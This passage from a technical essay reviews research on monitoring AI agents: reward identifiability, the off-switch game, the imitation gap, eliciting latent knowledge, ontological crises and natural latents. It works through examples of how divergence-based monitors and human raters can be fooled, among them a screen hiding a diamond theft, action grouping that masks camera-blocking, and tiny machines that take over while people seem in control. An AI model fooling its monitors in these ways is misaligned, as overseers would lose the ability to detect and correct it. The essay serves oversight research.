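| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | the person wants nothing |
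| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | the person never makes a mistake |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | the person always does the worst thing |

Each of these programs consists of the observed behaviour and a few extra lines. Any other explanation must also produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each of the person's biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

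Their other result doesn't need the conjecture. For any sensible pair $(p, R)$, define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and plans in the opposite way behaves identically. Describing this pair takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the original. (Program length depends on the programming language, and the results hold for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.)

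People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about goals and rationality that observation alone can't supply. In practice, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her in a game where she could see Bob's cards, assuming that she reads the cards correctly and still wants the same thing.

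The replies to the argument therefore add information or assumptions. Reddy and colleagues add tasks with known goals. If we know a player wanted to land, we can reject any planner that would have produced different actions from that goal. They also assume that the player's beliefs stay the same across tasks and that the player acts almost optimally given them. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in work that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. IR³ makes a stronger assumption by attributing every change in a language model's behaviour to its reward.

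People can also inspect an AI system's program. Armstrong and Mindermann write two versions of Alice as short programs, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. Readers can tell the two programs apart, provided that variables with names like "board" stand for what the names suggest, but neural networks don't come with such names.

### What training behaviour implies about a new environment

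An agent's past behaviour may not determine its beliefs, even if its goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent chooses whatever gives the best expected outcome according to its world model. They represent this model as a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors. Such a model also predicts what happens if someone intervenes to set a variable to a particular value. They call an agent grounded if its model correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. They ask what an observer who knows these effects can conclude about the agent's choices in other environments.

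In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its goal is for patients to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure and on hidden differences between five equally large groups of patients. After training, the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each group in training, and which would work with the second drug under each of two possible world models.

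| Group | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B | B | B |
| 2 | poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | B | A |

The two models make identical predictions in training, where treatment B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%. With the second drug, the first model predicts that B cures 80% and A cures 20%, while the second model predicts that B cures 40% and A cures 80%. Two agents with the same goal, each using one of these models, would choose the same treatment throughout training but different treatments afterwards.

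Bellot and colleagues derive the range of beliefs consistent with the training data. Let $\Delta$ be the recovery rate the agent expects with B minus the rate it expects with A, once everyone has good blood pressure.

1. The 40% of patients who had good blood pressure anyway show what happens to them. B cures all of them, or 40% of all patients, and A cures half of them, or 20%. Together they contribute $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ to $\Delta$.
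2. Nobody has seen the other 60% with good blood pressure. At worst for B, the agent believes that A would cure all of them and B none, which contributes $-0.6$. At best for B, it believes the reverse.
3. So $\Delta$ lies between $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ and $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$.

The range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the second model reaches the lower limit.

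The range narrows if the new situation was already common in training. Suppose a share $m$ of the patients had good blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them. The lower limit is then

$$0.5\,m - (1 - m) = 1.5\,m - 1,$$

which is positive if $m$ is more than two thirds. Beyond that point, every grounded agent that wants patients to recover must choose B. A monitor could use this in reverse. If the agent chose A anyway, it would have to have a different goal, misunderstand the training environment or choose badly by its own standards. Such an alarm would still need investigation, but an innocent difference in beliefs about untested situations could no longer explain it. Bellot and colleagues don't propose this use, and it would need an environment simple enough for people to calculate the bound.

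The assumptions can also be loosened, but this weakens the limits. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit in the original example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the observers and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the limit falls to −1 and past behaviour does not rule anything out. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the limits.

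Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for recovery. If at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as successes under the proxy, the lower limit is −0.64. If the relation between the proxy and recovery is unknown, the limit is −1 again. An observer who is unsure about the agent's goal therefore learns even less from its behaviour than one who is unsure only about its beliefs.

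### When the agent should act without asking

If people can't predict what an agent will do, they might want it to ask first. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives an AI a reason to ask. The AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the AI off. The AI and the person get the same payoff, but only the person knows what the action is worth. Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. On average, acting is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, because the person will switch the AI off if the action is bad.

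In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that the person in the original off-switch game knows everything the AI knows. They study what happens when each side sees something the other doesn't. In one of their games, an AI helps a person delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

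| Operating system | Payoff of running legacy code | Payoff of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person can't tell from its request which kind of code it has. With version 1.0, she expects $(3-5)/2 = -1$ from approving and refuses. With version 2.0, she expects $(-1+5)/2 = 2$ and approves. The average payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The AI and the person do best if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The legacy code contributes $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. The person approves modern code only if the computer runs version 2.0, which contributes $5/4 = 1.25$, so the average payoff is 1.75. If the AI asked before running legacy code on a computer with version 1.0, a refusal would be rational given what the person knows, but the two would miss a payoff of 3.

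A monitor that flagged every agent that avoids approval would flag this AI, even though it has exactly the person's goal. If the AI could report the type of code, it could do even better by always waiting for approval, because the person would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of $(3+5)/4 = 2$.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. Always waiting is optimal if the AI's observations add nothing to what the person knows, and never waiting is optimal if the person's observations add nothing to what the AI knows. Giving the person more information can nevertheless make the AI defer less, as they show with a game in which the operating system has three versions. When the person can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2, the AI's best strategy is always to wait. When she can see the whole number, its best strategy is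 to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Extra communication can have the same effect. For any number of messages that the AI can send, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which one more message changes its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting. With more information or more messages, the pair can better choose when to run the code, but sometimes only if the AI acts alone in some cases. If both sides play optimally, the extra information or messages never lower the expected payoff. So how often an agent asks for approval is a poor measure of whether it shares the person's goals.

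### How reliable the agent has to be

In these games, the AI's observations are always correct, but a real agent can be wrong about its private information, much as KataGo's evaluations were wrong in games it went on to lose.

Suppose the AI in the file game misidentifies the code with probability $e$. Running supposed legacy code without asking, and waiting otherwise, now earns $1.75 - 2e$ on average, while always waiting still earns 1. The AI would have to be wrong more than 37.5% of the time before always waiting became better. But this depends on the stakes. If running modern code on version 1.0 costs 50 instead of 5, always waiting still earns 1, but acting alone earns

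$$1.75 - 13.25\,e,$$

which is less than 1 if the AI is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time. (Refusing to run supposed legacy code at all becomes better than running it unasked at about 4.3%.)

An AI that is certain of its observations would calculate a payoff of 1.75 in both cases and see no reason to wait. So its own confidence can't determine when it may act alone. People would have to measure its error rate separately and allow fewer exceptions where mistakes do more harm.

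The argument for overriding people is also hard to limit, because if better information justifies it, better reasoning might too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. An agent that was slightly wrong about those preferences could do the same just as confidently.

Garber and colleagues assume that the AI and the person have identical payoffs, that asking carries no penalty and that they interact only once. A monitor can't assume identical payoffs, because its purpose is to check for different goals. An AI might act without asking to avoid either a mistaken refusal or a justified one. Knowing what the AI knew at the time would help to distinguish these cases, so a record of its observations could be more useful than a record of its requests.

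### An expert who sees more than the learner

The reference policy can also be better informed than the agent it judges. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. The people touch a fruit that looks ripe and leave it if it feels too hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it would pick too much unripe fruit if it copied them. It would do better to turn the fruit and look at it from all sides, but people never demonstrate this because they don't need to. Researchers call the loss of performance from such copying the imitation gap.

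Vuorio and colleagues illustrate it with two closed doors. Behind one is gold worth 10, and behind the other a tiger that costs 100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door. The learner doesn't know, but can listen for the tiger at a cost of 1. In half of the demonstrations the expert opens the left door and in half the right one, so a naive imitator opens a door at random. Ignoring discounting, it earns

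$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -45$$

on average. If listening always reveals the tiger, a learner that listens first earns $10 - 1 = 9$.

A learned copy of this expert would be a very bad reference policy. The copy gives each door a probability of 50% and listening a probability of zero, so an agent that picks a door at random has no divergence from it, while a careful agent that listens has infinite divergence. Asking the expert directly would at least show disagreement with the agent that guesses, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the expert would never listen either.

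Vuorio and colleagues' solution is to learn what the expert wants without copying what the expert does. It has three phases.

1. Infer a probability distribution over rewards from the demonstrations, taking into account that the expert knew something hidden, such as the tiger's position.
2. Add a prior belief about what it costs to gather information, since the demonstrations contain no evidence about this.
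3. Train an agent to do as well as possible on average, given its uncertainty about both the reward and the hidden facts.

The first phase matters because an expert's knowledge can make its goal look different. In one of their simulations, an expert takes an unpleasant route only when a better one is closed. An observer who doesn't account for the closures may conclude that the expert likes the unpleasant route. Agents trained on rewards inferred without accounting for the closures did worse than agents trained on rewards that accounted for them.

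In the second phase, designers choose the states in which the agent may explore and give them a reward of $k$ times the largest possible reward, with $k$ below 1. In the two-door problem, a reward of $-1$ for listening corresponds to $k = -0.1$. If listening is perfectly reliable, it is worthwhile whenever $10k + 10 > -45$, or $k > -5.5$, so a very rough guess at $k$ is good enough. If listening is unreliable, $k$ also determines how often the agent listens before it opens a door. Vuorio and colleagues found that a higher $k$ made the agent listen longer and find the gold more often, as long as $k$ stayed below 1. In a larger maze that the agent saw as an image, a range of middle values worked about as well as a reward written by hand, while other values led to too much or too little exploration.

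They acknowledge that the problem cannot be solved without some prior information about exploration. Their experiments used small simulated worlds, gave the agent the correct method for updating its beliefs about the hidden facts, and told it in advance which states it could explore. They suggest finding these states in larger environments by watching other policies that behave safely but are not expert.

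A monitor would similarly need a list of information-gathering actions that don't count as suspicious even though the reference never takes them. The list would also have to limit how often the agent may take these actions, because at $k = 1$ the agent in the two-door experiment kept listening and never opened either door.

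## When the agent and its judge divide the world into different concepts

The two drivers at the bridge disagreed about whether it was broken, and one look would have settled the question. Both could express that question because each had the concept of a broken bridge. An agent's model may also contain distinctions that its judge can't see or has no concept for, and then the judge can't ask the question on which the verdict depends.

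### A screen in front of the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, whose many sensors and motors protect a diamond. Nobody can work out by hand how to use all the motors against a thief, so an AI operates them. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence of actions whose video should earn a high rating.

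A video of the diamond on its pedestal earns the highest rating. The AI can get this video by stopping the thief, or by letting a screen showing the diamond end up in front of the camera. People who see only the video rate both plans equally. But the AI's predictor has to represent the screen somehow, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show after the theft. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting the AI to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

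Milder versions of this have happened in real training. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the people thought it was grasping the ball and rewarded it.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on them, because an AI that searches for plans that produce good-looking videos is also searching for ways to fool every camera at once.

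### Asking the reference about a translated state

The Polynomaly detectors could feed the agent's state directly into the reference policy, because both policies received the same kind of observations. If the two policies use different concepts, someone first has to translate. Let $s$ be a state in the agent's model and $\phi(s)$ the state in the reference's model that it translates to. The monitor then measures

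$$D(s) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\right).$$

The reference's probabilities can't depend on anything that $\phi$ leaves out. If two states have the same translation, the reference gives the same probabilities in both, and an agent that copies these probabilities has zero divergence in both.

Suppose the reference is a guard program that checks the camera image every minute and either waits or sounds the alarm. It waits with probability 98% if the image shows the diamond, and sounds the alarm with probability 98% if the pedestal looks empty. The agent waits with probability 98% in all three of the following situations.

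| What has happened | Translated state | Measured divergence | Divergence from a guard who knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | diamond visible | 0 | 0 |
| The diamond is gone, and a screen shows its picture | diamond visible | 0 | 3.7 nats |
| The diamond is in a safe under the pedestal | pedestal empty | 3.7 nats | 0 |

The monitor misses the theft whether the agent put up the screen or merely failed to react to it. An honest agent that noticed the screen and sounded the alarm with probability 98% would have a measured divergence of 3.7 nats, which is a worse score than that of the agent that keeps quiet.

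The last row shows the opposite error. A plan to hide the diamond from a thief is harmless, but it translates into an empty pedestal, which the guard takes to mean a theft.

The screen and the safe cause errors for different reasons. People know what a screen is, so a better translation of that state exists, and the error comes from translating through the camera image. But if the guard's only concepts for the diamond are "on the pedestal" and "stolen", no translation of the state involving the safe is correct, just as the cleaning robot had no correct label for a dog.

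Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which translation is easy. The predictor might store what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the SmartVault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A program can find the diamond's coordinates and check which of these places they belong to. The safe under the pedestal would count as inside the SmartVault, so the false alarm would disappear. Translation is easy here because the person's concept only summarises details that the predictor already stores.

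### Actions without a counterpart

To catch the agent while it is putting up the screen, the monitor must also translate actions. The agent chooses settings for many motors, whereas the reference may have only a few broad actions. The monitor can group the agent's settings under these actions and add up their probabilities, but grouping can reduce the KL divergence and never increases it.

Suppose the vault's panels can shade the diamond from the sun or swing in front of the camera. A reference that distinguished the two would shade the diamond with probability 19.9% and block the camera with probability 0.1%. The agent never shades the diamond and blocks the camera with probability 20%, and otherwise the two behave alike. Their divergence is

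$$0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.001} \approx 1.06 \text{ nats}.$$

If the reference knows only the action "adjust a panel", both policies choose it with probability 20%, and the divergence is zero.

Some of the agent's actions may not fit under any of the reference's actions. Suppose the agent changes the air pressure in the vault and the reference has no such action. If the monitor gives the action a reference probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite every time, even if the change is useful. If the monitor files it under the most similar familiar action, that may hide the change, as with the panels. If the monitor leaves such steps out of the score, the agent can do anything during them without changing its score.

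The SmartVault's designers avoid the problem by having people rate the predicted outcome instead of the actions. A monitor could also check whether the reference would accept an action's outcome. But it would need a forecast of the outcome and a reliable translation of the resulting state, which brings back the problem of the screen.

### Machines too small for the judge's concepts

Before the SmartVault work, Christiano considered what happens when the judge lacks a concept altogether. In one of his examples, an AI's model includes bacteria and a person's doesn't. Translating the AI's model into the person's discards the bacteria, so the person sees only that Alice is sick, and her illness seems unpredictable.

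In a more worrying example, an AI plans to build tiny machines that could easily overpower people, but when the plan is translated into human concepts, people appear to be in control. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, because he reasoned that events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand.

Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that would otherwise be random. Each event still looks like chance, but together they eventually lead people to choose to make more paperclips. If the AI arranged this, it has to represent the bias somewhere, so people could learn about the bias without understanding the machines. They also wouldn't have to judge the distant future right away. If they stayed safe and able to think, they could learn about the machines later.

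Christiano and colleagues build on this view when they restrict themselves to unambiguous questions that already make sense to people. They ask what an honest AI should say if tiny machines in Bob's brain control his answers. If someone asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he says 7, people expect no explanation beyond chance, so the AI doesn't have to mention the machines. If Bob says Paris is the capital of France, people assume he learned it. An AI that confirmed he had learned it would be wrong if a machine had replaced that part of his brain.

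The restriction gives some guidance even where the judge's theory is false. Suppose the judge believes that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten people catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, since the judge uses the word for whatever makes people fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma wasn't the cause. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy in such cases, and wouldn't count a mistake about miasma as a failure of a method.

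The optimistic argument is more convincing for people than for a fixed reference policy. People can learn what the machines are, but the reference keeps the concepts it had when its training stopped. As with move 37, a monitor may also have to decide before it can observe the consequences. If it uses the agent's forecast of them instead, it depends on the agent's model and on the agent reporting what that model contains.

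This dependence led Christiano to change his approach. He had been working on a training method that would favour honest answers because they made the whole system simpler to describe. But an honest answer requires a translation between the two models, which may be long and complicated. Predicting the video and then working out what a person would conclude from it requires only a description of how people see the world. Christiano thought this shortcut could well be simpler, though he wasn't sure of the argument. If so, training might produce the shortcut even when a better translation existed.

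### Two reporters with the same answers

He then studied, with Cotra and Xu, how to train a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and they can tell what happened. At least two different reporters would answer correctly in all of these cases.

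- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and translates it into human concepts.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would believe after watching it.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be fooled. With a screen in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. The easy cases therefore can't show which of the two training has produced. If people mislabelled some of these cases, the human simulator would fit the labels better, because it would reproduce the mistakes. In the terms used above, the human simulator sends every state through the image before it reaches the reference.

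Christiano and colleagues looked for training strategies that would favour the direct translator. For each one, they tried to describe a situation in which it would fail.

| Strategy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person who operated the vault label the video | The operator knows about tricks that onlookers miss | The reporter simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick people know |
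| Have AI assistants teach people more | People can then label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that people could discover only at far greater cost |
| Prefer simple reporters | Translating a few concepts may take less description than a whole human view of the world | With a large enough predictor, the translation becomes the longer description |
| Prefer fast reporters | The predictor has already worked out what happened | Simulating a person may still be cheaper than searching a huge model |
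| Penalise inconsistent answers across similar cases | A simulator reports tampering in one case and denies it in a nearly identical one | The reporter learns to give answers that look consistent |

To see how the operator strategy works, suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An onlooker thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were used and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator labels the case as tampering, so a reporter that imitates the onlooker gets it wrong. A reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses gets every training case right but still misses an attack that relies on physics people don't know.

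The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer in both vaults while the direct translator distinguishes them. But a reporter could get this reward without being more accurate, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

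These counterexamples show that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and training on easy questions might still produce an honest reporter in practice. Christiano put the chance that some strategy works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. As in the proof by Moya and colleagues, people need information from outside the training record, such as cases where they would have been fooled but learned the truth another way.

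### When a corridor turns out to be longer

Another approach derives the translation from the structure of the two models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world. Its goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the old model defines by the movement of atoms. If the new model is based on quantum physics and contains no clearly defined atoms, the goal may no longer have meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

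The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. de Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and the agent may manipulate the readings. The screen in the SmartVault is an example of such manipulation.

de Blanc instead translates each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. If $\phi(z \mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $z$, and $U$ is the old goal, the new state is worth

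$$U_{\mathrm{new}}(s) = \sum_z \phi(z \mid s)\, U(z).$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also uses a translation $\beta$ in the other direction and requires each model to be able to stand in for the other. For example, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what happens if it moves left, and translate the result back. This should give about the same prediction as the new model. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the two models' predictions for action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ their predictions of what the sensors show. The translations should minimise

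$$\sum_x D\left(T_1^x \,\|\, \beta\, T_0^x \phi\right) + D\left(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\right) + \sum_x D\left(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \beta\right) + D\left(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \beta\right),$$

where $D$ adds up the KL divergences over all states. (The printed formula has extra factors in the sensor terms, but they contradict the text and don't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

In the test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search for the best translation between the old and new models, repeated ten times from random starting points, matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle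 square with the old second or third, with a probability of about one half each. The right end is still worth 1 and every other square 0, which is the desired result.

At the middle square, such a translation would make a monitor record the translation's uncertainty as a disagreement. Suppose a reference policy has a world model with four squares and always walks to the nearest end, so it goes left from the first two and right from the other two. Translated to the middle of five squares, it goes left or right with about equal probability. An agent that always goes right from there has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats from the translated policy, and so does one that always goes left, although both ends are equally near.

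de Blanc's criterion does use more information than the camera image alone. If the judge's model contains a state for a screen, an action such as walking into the vault leads to different results from that state and from the one with a real diamond. A translation that confused the two would then make worse predictions and get a higher total. This stops helping once the tampering is so thorough that no available action reveals it.

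The method also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions, so it does not help with the air pressure in the vault. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the sensors or actions change, describes the method as improvised and too slow for large models, and tests it only on the corridor.

### Matching a verdict to what the judge believed

A fooled judge's feedback is still useful if someone knows what the judge believed. People who reward a robot hand because they wrongly believe it grasped a ball still show that they value grasping. Lang and Forré propose treating such feedback as an evaluation of what the judge believed the agent did, and they describe when this reveals the judge's true values.

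In their model, the judge thinks in features, such as whether a piece of code is simple. Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present in behaviour $\xi$, $\epsilon_i(o)$ how strongly the judge believes it is present after observing $o$, and $R_i$ how much the judge values it. The true value and the judge's rating are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i, \qquad G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i.$$

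The same values $R_i$ appear in both formulas. Someone who knows the features and the judge's beliefs about them can treat the ratings as equations for these values.

In one of the paper's examples, a person rates blocks of code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table shows how strongly the person perceives each feature. The ratings are an addition to the example and are based on assumed values of −5 for security vulnerabilities, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

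| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the person overlooks. If the person rates only blocks A to D, the ratings determine the values of the other three features but are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. An AI trained on the result might then learn to put vulnerabilities into its code. Block E solves this because the person notices its vulnerability. They rate it 5 lower than block D, which looks the same except for the vulnerability, so a vulnerability is worth −5. The true value of block D is therefore $3 - 5 = -2$, although the person gave it a 3.

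Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no uncertainty about the true value of any behaviour. It is complete if adding and subtracting multiples of the believed feature strengths can produce every true combination of features. The judge can therefore be wrong in some cases, as long as every feature that matters shows up in others. Blocks A to D don't meet this condition, because the believed strength of vulnerability is zero in all four.

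Because nobody knows a person's exact list of features, Lang and Forré ask when another model can replace the person's. In their definition, a model covers the person's if, for any values the person might hold, some values in the model produce the same true returns and the same ratings. A model does this if a single linear translation turns both its features into the person's features and its version of the beliefs into the person's beliefs. If the covering model is also complete, it leads to the correct values.

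For example, a model with separate features for two kinds of vulnerability can cover the person's model, which has a single feature for both, because adding the two features gives the person's. But having more features requires more evidence. If block E contains the first kind, its rating no longer determines the value of the second, and someone has to find a block in which the person notices the second kind. A model doesn't cover the person's if it has no feature for vulnerabilities and none can be built from its other features.

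The calculation for block D also requires somebody to know that the vulnerability exists. Lang and Forré suggest taking both the features and the judge's beliefs from the internal activity of large pretrained networks. They find this plausible because sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that IR³ uses to split up a reward, translate such activity linearly into features people can interpret. They haven't tested the proposal. The person must also notice some examples of every important feature, and there may be none for a new kind of tampering.

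### Concepts that two models must share

Human and machine concepts may also be closer than the SmartVault example suggests. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. Christiano and colleagues are less confident, because much of what happens inside language models is still hard to interpret. Wentworth and Lorell derive a condition under which a concept is certain to carry over from one model to another.

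Wentworth and Lorell study two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly. Here, one agent is the judge and the other is the agent under suspicion. Each agent's variables must mediate between the observations, which means that once the variables are known, one observation provides no further information about the other. A variable is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine it, and natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

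The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately natural. One can estimate it well from any sizeable region, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

If the judge's concept is natural, the other agent's variables determine it. Both observations contain information about the concept, and the agent's variables account for everything the observations share, so those variables must contain this information too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The agent could use either the first or the second observation as its variable, since each accounts for what the two share. The agent's variable is guaranteed to determine the judge's concept in both cases only if the concept is recoverable from each observation alone, that is, redundant.

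The result also holds approximately. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

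The approximate version is much less reassuring when applied to the SmartVault. Suppose the diamond is missing in 1% of cases, and a screen hides the theft in half of these. A scale under the pedestal always registers whether the diamond is there. The camera alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.045 bits about the diamond, less than in the coin example. But thefts are so rare that the total uncertainty about the diamond is only 0.081 bits. The theorem allows an error of up to 0.09 bits, which is more than this total, so it guarantees nothing. An agent whose only variable is the camera image satisfies the conditions and misses half of the thefts.

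The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose predictions differ, such as the drivers at the bridge. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when it guarantees that a translation exists, the agents still have to find it.

Designers could use the result to choose concepts for a monitor, preferring those that several independent sensors reveal. A screen in front of one camera would then make its readings conflict with those of the other sensors. But if an agent regularly tampered with all the sensors in the same way, their readings would match again, and the concept they shared would be the picture the agent wanted people to see.
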